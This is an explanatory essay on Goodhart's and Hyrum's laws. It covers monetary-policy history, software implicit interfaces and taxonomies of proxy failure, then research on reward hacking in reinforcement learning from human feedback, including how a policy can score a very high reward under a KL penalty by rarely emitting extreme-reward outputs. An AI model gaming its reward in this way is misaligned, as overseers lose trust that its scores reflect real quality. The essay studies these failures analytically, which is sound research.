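# Goodhart's law and Hyrum's law: proxies, implicit interfaces, and whether the two heuristics hold for AI

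## What do Goodhart's law and Hyrum's law say?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people base decisions on it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. Hyrum's law, from software engineering, is that once a system has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, whatever the system's makers have promised. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, arrived at it while maintaining code that the whole company shares. Both laws are rules of thumb, which each man drew from practical trouble at his own institution. Engineers and researchers now apply Goodhart's law to AI models that developers train or compare on a score, and Hyrum's law to products that stop working when a provider replaces the underlying model. Whether the laws hold for AI depends on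 exactly what each one means. For Goodhart's law, that is less clear than its fame suggests, because someone else wrote the sentence that most people quote.

A goal is what the person measuring wants. A head teacher, for example, wants children who can read. A proxy is a quantity that she can measure and uses in place of the goal, such as the average mark in a reading test.

### The Bank of England's money equation

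For the central bankers of the early 1970s, the goal was low inflation and the proxy was the quantity of money in the economy. The two were linked by a demand-for-money function, an equation that predicts how much money people and firms will want to hold, given their incomes and interest rates. If the equation is stable, a central bank can choose the growth in incomes it wants and calculate the growth in money that fits. The International Monetary Fund, which came to Britain's support after the devaluation of 1967, used this method to set ceilings on credit for the countries that borrowed from it. Many British economists disliked the idea, and the Bank of England had no specialist in monetary theory on its staff.

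In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank asked him to find out whether the British equation was predictable. He worked on it with Andrew Crockett, and their results appeared in the Bank's *Quarterly Bulletin* in 1970. They found that the relationship was "quite stable" for both narrow money (M1, roughly cash and current accounts) and broad money (£M3, which includes deposits that earn interest). The Bank preferred £M3, largely because its economists could break down changes in £M3 into the lending behind them.

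Since 1939 the authorities had limited bank lending directly, almost without a break, and Bank officials had come to think that the limits were doing growing harm and becoming easier to dodge. The officials now used the equation to argue that if the demand for money was stable, and fell reliably when interest rates rose, then interest rates could replace the limits. The Treasury feared an explosion of credit but gave way, and in 1971 the Bank published the new regime under the title *Competition and Credit Control*.

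Bank lending and £M3 then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation predicted, even though interest rates reached 13% in the autumn of 1973. Goodhart writes that the function "broke down within a couple of years of being estimated". Critics thought monetary policy had simply been too lax, but Goodhart puts much of the blame on the reform. Banks were now free to compete for deposits and offered much better interest on them, so people had reason to hold more £M3 than the old equation predicted. For a while, deposit rates were so high that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money, which increased £M3 without financing anything.

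Meanwhile, the equation for M1 continued to hold through the same boom. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad. Between 1972 and 1974, demand-for-money equations performed poorly in most developed countries, and the one that failed worst was almost always for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In his later account, *Goodhart's law*, he repeats a remark attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

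This evidence is only suggestive. An oil shock, a surge of inflation and a property crash happened in the same years and, as Goodhart grants, would have disturbed the equations anyway. Those shocks less easily explain why the chosen aggregates did worst, but the way they were chosen could. Central banks had tended to choose whichever aggregate had looked most stable so far, and the best-looking of several noisy series will usually do worse afterwards even if nobody reacts to the choice (one of four mechanisms of proxy failure that later writers distinguish). One equation had collapsed, but £M3 had not become useless. It surged and fell before inflation did, and nearly all British monetarists came out of the episode more convinced than before that broad money was the thing to watch.

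### A footnote in Sydney

Goodhart (1975), in *Problems of monetary management*, presented the British experience to a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. The abstract of the reprint, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes that experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy". In a footnote to the paper, he jokingly stated what he called Goodhart's Law, that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

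He quotes it this way in *Goodhart's law*, but in the memoir the same joke is about governments. Whenever one of them "seeks to rely on" a regularity for control purposes, "that regularity will collapse". Both accounts cite the 1984 reprint, and other writers have copied both versions. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) includes "tend to", while *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) omits it.

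Those two words allow for exceptions. Without them, a single regularity that survived its use for control would refute the law. The evidence in 1975 could support no more than the hedged version, which is also the fairer one to hold Goodhart to. But because he gave no rate and no conditions, no single case can count against it.

Goodhart writes that the line was "humorous, throwaway" and rested on "some limited empirical observation", with no deeper analysis. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says he is better known for it than for maybe hundreds of more serious academic articles. Other economists took it more seriously. Chrystal and Mizen wrote a history of the law and its meaning for monetary policy, published as a chapter in *Central Banking, Monetary Theory and Practice*, a volume in Goodhart's honour.

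### The sentence about measures and targets

Steele, an economist at Lancaster University, illustrates Goodhart's point with wedding rings. People buy rings shortly before they marry, and many of them have children afterwards, so the number of rings sold this spring should help predict the number of births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. Nobody in this example is cheating or trying to hit a number, and neither were the banks of 1972, which were after market share.

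The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, described the law as the rule that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". He considered it the inevitable corollary of accountability, which he regarded as a modern invention. A year later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Hoskin's rule its familiar wording. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), she argued that the growing apparatus for auditing British universities endangered the work it evaluated. Her example was the 2.1, the upper second-class degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

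Strathern's sentence is more succinct than Goodhart's law but makes a different claim, although McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge scientist who set out this line of descent on his website, describes it as a more general statement of the same law. Goodhart wrote about a relationship between quantities and what happens to it when an authority uses it for control. An economist can check this by estimating the equation before and after. Hoskin and Strathern wrote about a single measure and the people judged by it, and nobody can check their claim without first deciding what makes a measure good. If nearly every student gets a 2.1, the degree no longer distinguishes between them, though each may have earned it honestly. If students cheat, their marks may still vary widely but be a poor guide to who has learnt anything. A test for one of these problems will miss the other. Hoskin and Strathern also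 left out Goodhart's hedge, and Hoskin applied the claim to "every" measure.

McIntyre also compares the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, arguing that measuring a system usually disturbs it. The comparison seems wrong, at least for the original case. Goodhart had fitted his equation to past figures for £M3, and collecting those figures had not visibly harmed the equation. The problems began when officials relied on the equation to change the rules.

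### Campbell and Lucas

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it will face and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. A short note, *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, says that Goodhart's law is about the value of a measure, while Campbell's is about the social pressure and corruption that the measure causes. Many of the examples people give of Goodhart's law, such as teachers who drill for the exam, are really examples of Campbell's. Campbell was probably first, too. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) mentions presenting a version of the paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's paper in Sydney, and Jeffery Rodamar has since argued that Campbell's formulations go back to 1969. Manheim (2020),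 in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, cites Rodamar and concludes that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently.

In his 1976 critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued that economists cannot use statistical relationships estimated from behaviour under one policy to predict what will happen under another, because people behave differently once the policy changes. Goodhart considers this the core of his own law, but adds that authorities want to show they have met the targets they set, and may ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the result. Steele explains that Lucas allowed an exception, since a model that already includes how rational people would react to a policy can still make valid predictions after the policy changes. Goodhart's footnote has no such exception, and Steele suspects him of overstating the case for effect.

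### A line number at Google

Hyrum's law is also about people adapting to a system in ways its designers did not plan. But the system is software, and problems arise when its owners want to change it.

An interface is the part of a system through which others use it, such as a car's steering wheel and pedals. The implementation is the part behind the interface that does the work, such as the engine and wheels. When the users are themselves programs, engineers call the interface an API, for application programming interface. The contract is what the provider of an interface has promised about its behaviour, as when a railway promises in its timetable that a train will leave at 8:05. The implicit interface is the unpromised behaviour that users have come to rely on. If the 8:05 always stops with a door opposite the stairs, regular passengers will learn to wait there, and a few will plan a tight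 connection around it. If the railway then buys trains with the doors in other places, those passengers may miss their connections, even though it never promised where the doors would be. Engineers call it a breaking change when the provider alters something and a user's working arrangement fails.

Wright spent five years improving Google's core libraries for the programming language C++, then moved to tools that change code across the whole company, hundreds of millions of lines of it. In 2024 he described one of the incidents behind the law on SE Radio, a podcast for software engineers. While his team was reorganising the basic functions that Google's programs use to handle files, somebody edited a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The edit shifted the lines below it, and a test elsewhere in the company began to fail. The test's author had pasted an error message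 into it word for word, including the number of the line that produced the message. This is bad practice, as Wright says, but the line number was visible, so a test came to depend on it.

After enough failures of this kind, Wright stated the general rule: "With a sufficient number of users of an API ..." He credits the name to Titus Winters, a colleague who popularised the idea and edited *Software Engineering at Google* (2020) with him. He does not claim that the observation was new, and mentions that the webcomic xkcd has a strip about it.

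Wright states Hyrum's law more strongly under its older name, the Law of Implicit Interfaces, saying that with enough use, no implementation stays private. He describes this as happening slowly, while users hardly notice. If a system happens to answer quickly, people build things that need quick answers, and its owners can then no longer make it slower, even though no document ever mentioned speed. Other users depend on other details. With enough users, the implicit interface eventually coincides with the implementation, so any change will upset somebody. The owners then have to preserve even their old mistakes, which programmers call bug-for-bug compatibility.

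Wright claims that each observable behaviour has at least one user who depends on it. Most users may not depend on it, and any one user may not depend on very much. If each user independently has a probability *p* of relying on some quirk, such as the order in which a program happens to list its results, the chance that at least one of *n* users relies on it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 10,000, that chance is about 10% for 1,000 users and 63% for 10,000. It is nearly certain for 100,000 users, though on average only about ten of them would notice if the quirk went away.

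So "all" is believable as a limit for very popular systems, but a provider with a few hundred customers may never get close to it. Wright does not specify how many users are "sufficient", which makes his law about as hard to refute as Goodhart's "tend to". If someone finds a behaviour that nobody depends on, a defender of the law can always reply that the system needs more users. The law also omits the useful quantities, which are what share of changes break something, for how many people, and how badly.

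## Why does a proxy fail when it is optimised, and when does it not?

Goodhart did not explain why a regularity should collapse under pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It defines a Goodhart effect as any case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. This includes some fairly harmless cases, because the goal can keep improving while the relationship fades. It therefore helps to distinguish a weak Goodhart effect, in which pushing the proxy further no longer helps the goal, from a strong one, in which it harms the goal.

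### Regressional: the best score is partly luck

Suppose a head teacher gives every child in her school the same test to find the best reader. Each mark reflects how well the child reads, plus some luck with the questions. The child with the top mark is probably a good reader who was also lucky, and will probably do a little worse on a second test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which gives the mechanism its name.

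In a simple model, the proxy is *M* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is the goal and *E* is the error. *V* and *E* are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they have the same distribution, they also have the same expected value when all we know is that *M* = *m*. The two expected values must add up to *m*, so the expected value of *V* is *m*/2.

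A chooser now picks the candidate with the highest *M* out of 100. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and *M* has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's *M* averages about 3.55. Half of that, 1.77, is *V*. A chooser who could see *V* directly would average 2.51. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's *V* averages about 2.72, against a possible 3.85. In both cases the chooser gets 71% of the *V* available, which matches the correlation of 0.71 between *V* and *M*.

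As the pool grows, the winner's score overstates the winner's *V* by more, but *V* still rises, so this mechanism alone causes no harm. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effect "cannot be avoided", which is true of any inexact measure, but a more accurate measure reduces the overstatement. If the teacher averaged four such tests, the top scorer among 100 children would have an expected *V* of 2.24 instead of 1.77.

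This fits the central banks that chose whichever monetary aggregate had looked most stable, though the post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that it does not feel like what the original law was about.

### Extremal: nobody has data that far out

A proxy may track the goal well in every observed case and badly elsewhere. Selecting for extreme scores will yield cases unlike those observed.

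Sometimes a proxy fails because its formula was always too simple. A drug's benefit might be *d* − 0.05*d*² for a dose of *d* units. A doctor whose patients have all taken 2 units or less would hardly notice the squared term, and might conclude that the benefit is proportional to the dose. The real benefit peaks at 10 units and falls to zero at 20. At 30 units the drug does serious harm, although the doctor's formula predicts a greater benefit than at any lower dose.

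In other cases the formula is right for the range observed, but the relationship it describes changes outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were designed for. A reading near the gauge's limit may then come with far more damage than past readings would suggest.

Observations from the extreme region would prevent both failures, and so would a rule against going beyond the range of the data. More data from the ordinary range would help the doctor, who could eventually detect the curve, but would not help the owner of the wind gauge.

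### Causal: the intervention changes the relationship

Someone may also act on the system instead of choosing among the cases it offers. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be perfectly accurate, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind there. (When a prediction changes what it predicts, researchers speak of performative prediction.)

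A milder version occurs in schools. Scores on two different tests are correlated, partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everybody in test technique, that difference shrinks, and a score on one test becomes a poorer guide to the other. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the students need not be any worse off. At the other extreme, a teacher could rewrite the marks, which would raise the proxy without changing what the students know.

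The British reform of 1971 belongs here too, at least in part, since it gave people a new reason to hold £M3.

To avoid this failure, the planner needs to know what causes what. Past correlations do not reveal this, but an experiment can. For example, if a school trains a random half of its pupils and then tests how well all of them read, it will find out whether the training improves reading or only marks.

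### Adversarial: other people have their own goals

The usual example is the cobra effect. British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the story "supposed", but it still illustrates how a proxy can fail. The reward gave people a reason to increase the proxy, the number of dead cobras, and they found a way to do so that the authorities had not considered.

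Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a case without any reward, which they associate with Campbell's law. Suppose a committee funds the research proposals with the highest scores, and each score is the proposal's merit plus an error *X*. A head of department wants more laboratory space. He knows how the scoring works, so he submits proposals that need a lot of space and have a large *X*. The need for space may be unrelated to the score across all possible proposals, but the two are related among the proposals the committee funds, and the committee ends up serving his goal.

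More past data will not solve this, because people behaved differently before they had a reason to manipulate the score. The committee could inspect the merit of some funded projects directly, or keep some of the scoring criteria secret. Both have drawbacks, and secret criteria tend to leak.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful, and this criticism is partly justified. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that adversarial failures occur through the other three mechanisms. The banks of 1972 had different goals from the Bank of England and helped make its equation fail, so that failure was arguably adversarial as well as causal. The four mechanisms are therefore more useful as a checklist than as mutually exclusive categories.

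### Why rare, large errors matter so much

In the normal example, harder selection always gave a higher *V*. That result depends on the shape of the error's distribution, especially its tail, which covers rare, large values.

The table gives the average *V* of the candidates with the highest *M*, for three kinds of error. *V* is always standard normal and independent of the error. The exponential error exceeds *x* with probability e⁻ˣ. The power-law error is at least 1 and exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³.

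| Candidates kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 9.5% | 1.26 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| Top 1.1% | 1.86 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Top 0.0001% | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With normal error, the goal keeps rising. With exponential error, it levels off, which is a weak Goodhart effect. With power-law error, it rises and then falls almost all the way back, which is a strong Goodhart effect. Yet before optimisation the power-law proxy looks like the best of the three, because its correlation with *V* among all candidates is 0.76, against 0.71 for the other two.

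For example, an average candidate, with *V* = 0, needs an error of at least 10 to score 10, while a very good one, with *V* = 2, needs an error of at least 8. If errors are normal, the good candidate is about 80 million times as likely to score that high, so a score of 10 is strong evidence of a high *V*. If errors are exponential, the good candidate is 7.4 times as likely, and this ratio is the same for every high score. If errors follow the power law, the ratio is about 2 for a score of 10 and only 1.06 for a score of 100. Being good then makes almost no difference to who gets the highest scores, so the top scorers are about as good as everybody else.

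A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that the probability of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is very large.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results of this kind for several pairs of distributions, nearly always assuming that the error is independent of the goal. When both the goal and the error are normal, the correlation among the top candidates goes to zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal levels off. With the same goal and a power-law error, the correlation among the top candidates turns negative, and the expected goal eventually returns to its value without selection.

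The goal's tail also matters. If both the goal and the error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, extreme scores are excellent evidence of an extreme goal. For example, if a few research projects are worth thousands of times more than the rest, a committee with a moderately noisy score should be very selective. If the error has the much heavier tail, the Goodhart effect is strong again, though it may appear only under very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it starts only when selection narrows to about one candidate in four million.

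They also suggest that, if the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe share is about half. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is much too cautious as general advice. They derived it for small, heavy-tailed errors and a goal with an upper limit. In the power-law column of the table, following it would mean keeping at least 87% of candidates, although the average *V* keeps rising until only about the top tenth are kept.

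### A penalty for straying too far

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict human judgements and then train the language model to get a high reward. As a standard defence against flaws in this proxy, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the probability that the new model gives an output, *Q* is the probability that the original gives it, and the sum is over all outputs. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. Developers hope that the reward model will be accurate enough for outputs similar to those they trained it on.

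Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this defence can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed. A new model can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

It can do this by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely producing an output with an enormous reward. Suppose the original model's rewards follow the power law above. If the new model gives a total probability of 1% to outputs with a reward above 1,000, its average reward rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. If it instead gives a total probability of one in 100,000 to outputs with a reward above a million, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003. But if rewards are exponentially distributed, raising the average by about 10 in this way requires a divergence of about 10, no matter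 how rare and extreme the outputs are.

If the goal itself is light-tailed, a tiny divergence also means that the goal's average value can hardly have changed. The new model then gets a very high reward but is no better than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though "catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieved nothing, and the model need not be worse than before.

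They also proved that if the error has a thin enough tail and is independent of a goal that has no upper limit, the goal grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. The best model under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Since the reward is goal plus error, this factor splits into one part for the goal and one for the error. When the two are independent, optimisation raises each separately, so a large error does not stop the goal from growing.

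Kwa and colleagues proved that models fitting the bad case exist, but not that training will find them. They think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase reward and divergence together. They also tested two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. When they searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This is decent evidence about two fairly small models from 2023, but they searched only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a stronger optimiser might find something they missed.

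A developer can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. This works if the extreme values were mostly error, but it creates a new problem if they were real. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading AI would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its developers clipped its profits to a narrow range.

### When the error depends on the goal

Based on the tail results, the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises against optimising too hard if the error is heavy-tailed, but says "you can go full speed ahead" if it is light-tailed. The post assumes that the error is independent of the true value, and without that assumption the advice for light-tailed error is unsafe.

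Kwa and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Let *V* be standard normal. Candidates with *V* between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of *V*. But an extremely high score almost always belongs to a mediocre candidate with a big error, because truly extreme candidates are much rarer. So *V* stays bounded however high the score. (They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the mediocre candidates closest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score.) They suspect that some dependence between error and *V* also explains why earlier experiments on language models found that quality fell even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

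El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a much worse case, in which selection makes the goal fall without limit. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so the proxy would pass the usual checks for bias and noise. But the tail of the error gets heavier as the goal gets worse, so the highest scores come from candidates that do terribly on the goal.

Dependence between the goal and the error need not be harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied a goal and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. Among candidates whose proxy exceeds a high threshold *m*, the expected goal is approximately *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this gives *m*/2, as in the head teacher's test.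 Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the expected goal keeps rising with *m*. But it is enough for *a* + *c* to be positive, which means that the proxy and the goal were positively correlated to begin with. Hardly anybody would choose a proxy without that correlation.

They call this outcome benign because the goal grows without limit, even though its correlation with the proxy among the top candidates goes to zero. Correlation is therefore a poor test of whether to stop selecting. In the head teacher's example, the correlation between *V* and *M* is only about 0.30 within the top 1%, but selecting harder still improves the goal.

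In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed, and the largest errors are concentrated where the goal is close to zero, its minimum. As the proxy rises, the goal falls towards that minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, even though a lighter tail is usually safer when errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi chose this dependence between error and goal for the example, so it shows only that the usual pattern can reverse. They also use "strong" more narrowly than the 2024 paper, only for a goal that falls to its minimum. A goal that rises and then falls back to its starting point, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang called strong, would be weak under the narrower definition.

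El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that harmful dependence might come in practice from feedback between an algorithm and its users, and illustrate this with a simulated recommender system. Users' tastes drift towards what the system has already shown them. The designers choose among 100,000 settings by predicting user satisfaction with a model that underestimates this drift. Across the settings, the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction is 0.8, but the setting with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, has an actual satisfaction of 986. The best available setting would have reached 56,539.

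Much of this collapse comes from how El-Mhamdi and Hoang defined satisfaction. A user gets up to 100,000 points in a round for an exact match but only about 100 for content that is off by 0.1, so a small mistake about tastes removes nearly the whole score. They say the example is not compelling evidence about real systems.

### Can a proxy be safe however hard one pushes it?

All these results depend on how the errors are distributed. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues looked for a guarantee that holds however the errors are distributed. They compare policies, which are rules for what an AI system does in each situation. A proxy is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the goal. It is unhackable if no such pair exists, so a change of policy that raises the proxy never lowers the goal.

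Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that gives the robot one point each for the attic and the bedroom, but none for the kitchen, is incomplete but unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

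Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot can act at random. On average, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and has a 90% chance of cleaning the attic scores 0.9 points and gives the owner 1.9 clean rooms. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, its score rises to 1, but the owner gets only one clean room.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal is constant and so ranks no policy above another. The same is true if the robot may use only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness. An unhackable proxy that differs from the goal is guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite, and even then it may not be one that anybody would think of using.

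I would be wrong to read this theorem as saying that optimising any imperfect proxy ends badly.

The theorem requires only one badly ranked pair of policies, and training may never come near it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a proxy as hackable even if its only fault is giving a low score to some very good policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the proxy would undervalue doing so.

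### Knowing when to stop

If almost every proxy is hackable, the practical question is how far to optimise it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) answers this with geometry. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The goal and the proxy are each a direction in this space, and a policy's score on either one is how far it lies in that direction. The smaller the angle between the two directions, the better the proxy.

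A walker who wants to go north has a compass that points north-east. Following it takes him further north until he meets a fence that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. He can still get further north-east by walking east-south-east along the fence, but every step now takes him south. The faces of the solid, which represent the limits of what any policy can do, act like this fence. A strong Goodhart effect can begin only when the optimisation reaches one of them.

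The effect often fails to appear because the walker never loses ground if the compass is nearly right, or if following the fence still leads towards the goal. Karwowski and colleagues optimised random proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares, and performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it can't be used as an estimate for real systems. But the experiments show that a strong effect is far from inevitable even when the proxy is wrong.

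Their stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and goal. A step at an angle φ to the proxy could be up to φ + θ away from the goal, and beyond 90 degrees it would do harm. The optimiser should therefore stop once φ exceeds 90° − θ. The walker's compass is off by 45 degrees, and the path along the fence is 67.5 degrees away from north-east, so he should stop at the fence. In practice, the optimiser measures how much the proxy improves for a given change in the policy, and stops when the improvement is too small.

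The rule prevented every fall in the goal in their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It stops as soon as further optimisation might reduce any one goal within the permitted angle, even if most of those goals, perhaps including the real one, would still have gained. If θ is too small, the guarantee disappears, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

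### Which assumptions can anybody check?

Most of these theorems require knowledge that people who need a proxy do not have. The tail results describe behaviour in the limit, but a thousand measurements are unlikely to include an error that occurs once in a million cases. Strictly speaking, a language model with a limited input length cannot have a heavy-tailed reward, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. Whether a proxy fails in practice depends on how its errors behave over the range that the optimiser can reach, and that range grows as optimisers improve.

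Independence is even harder to establish. All of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results except their worst case assume it, as do the reassuring results of Kwa and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues' proof that a KL penalty can fail does not assume it. To check independence, a developer would have to measure the goal for the highest-scoring outputs, where mistakes in the proxy are most likely to matter. Majka and El-Mhamdi don't assume independence, but their results require knowing exactly how the goal and the error vary together. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about errors, but certifying a particular proxy as unhackable would require knowing how the goal ranks every policy.

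The angle θ is a little easier to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements of the true reward, where these are available. But a developer who can get such judgements could more simply have experts judge a sample of the highest-scoring results during training, and stop when the results no longer improve in their judgement. This requires no assumption about tails or angles, but the experts must still be able to recognise a good result, and their judgements are also a proxy.

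## What happens when engineering teams are managed by numbers?

Experts can judge a sample of the work, but a company with hundreds of programmers produces far more code than they could read. Managers therefore tend to count something. The table lists five things they count, what they presumably want from each, and the easiest way for a programmer to raise the count without providing what they want. A ticket is a recorded request to fix or build something. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before merging them into the product. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, so the number of tokens measures how much somebody uses AI.

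| Proxy | Goal | Cheapest way to raise the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Working features | Write the same feature at greater length |
| Test coverage (the share of the code that automatic tests run) | Few bugs reach users | Add tests that run the code but never check the result |
| Closed tickets | Users' problems solved | Split one problem into several tickets, or close tickets without fixing anything |
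| Merged pull requests | Useful changes to the product | Split one change into several |
| Tokens used | Useful work done faster | Leave an AI agent running on a pointless task |

For example, a test can run a shop's sales tax calculation without checking the result. This raises coverage, but the test will still pass if the tax is wrong.

The existence of a cheap trick doesn't prove that anybody uses it. For tokens, though, there are reports that people did.

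### Counting tokens

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which ranked about 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they used. Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). The Decoder reports that some of them left AI agents running for hours. Amazon employees built a similar ranking, and staff there reportedly gave the company's AI tool trivial tasks to climb it. These stories rely on what some employees told journalists, so they are decent evidence that people padded their token use but not of how common it was.

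It is also unclear how good a proxy token use was to begin with. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". If so, this may be partly because good engineers find more uses for AI. Rewarding everybody else for using as many tokens would not make them good engineers, which is an example of the causal mechanism.

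Tracking token counts makes more sense if the goal is just to get people to try the tools. Gil Luria, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, thinks most people won't change how they work without an incentive. But once everybody has tried the tools, raising the count mostly adds to the bill. By April 2026, Uber had exceeded its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and its chief operating officer said the gains had not kept pace with the spending, according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*.

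### A mandate to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a target closer to actual work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The official measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

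The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more.

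The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, put the average increase at about 14% and 18%. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

They also checked in four ways whether developers had gamed the target:

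- **Timing.** Output changed little at the date of the mandate. It rose when each developer started using AI.
- **Size.** The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with 10 lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Splitting would have made pull requests smaller.
- **Type.** At the April 2026 level of use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. So the extra ones were not mainly routine maintenance.
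- **Hours.** Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

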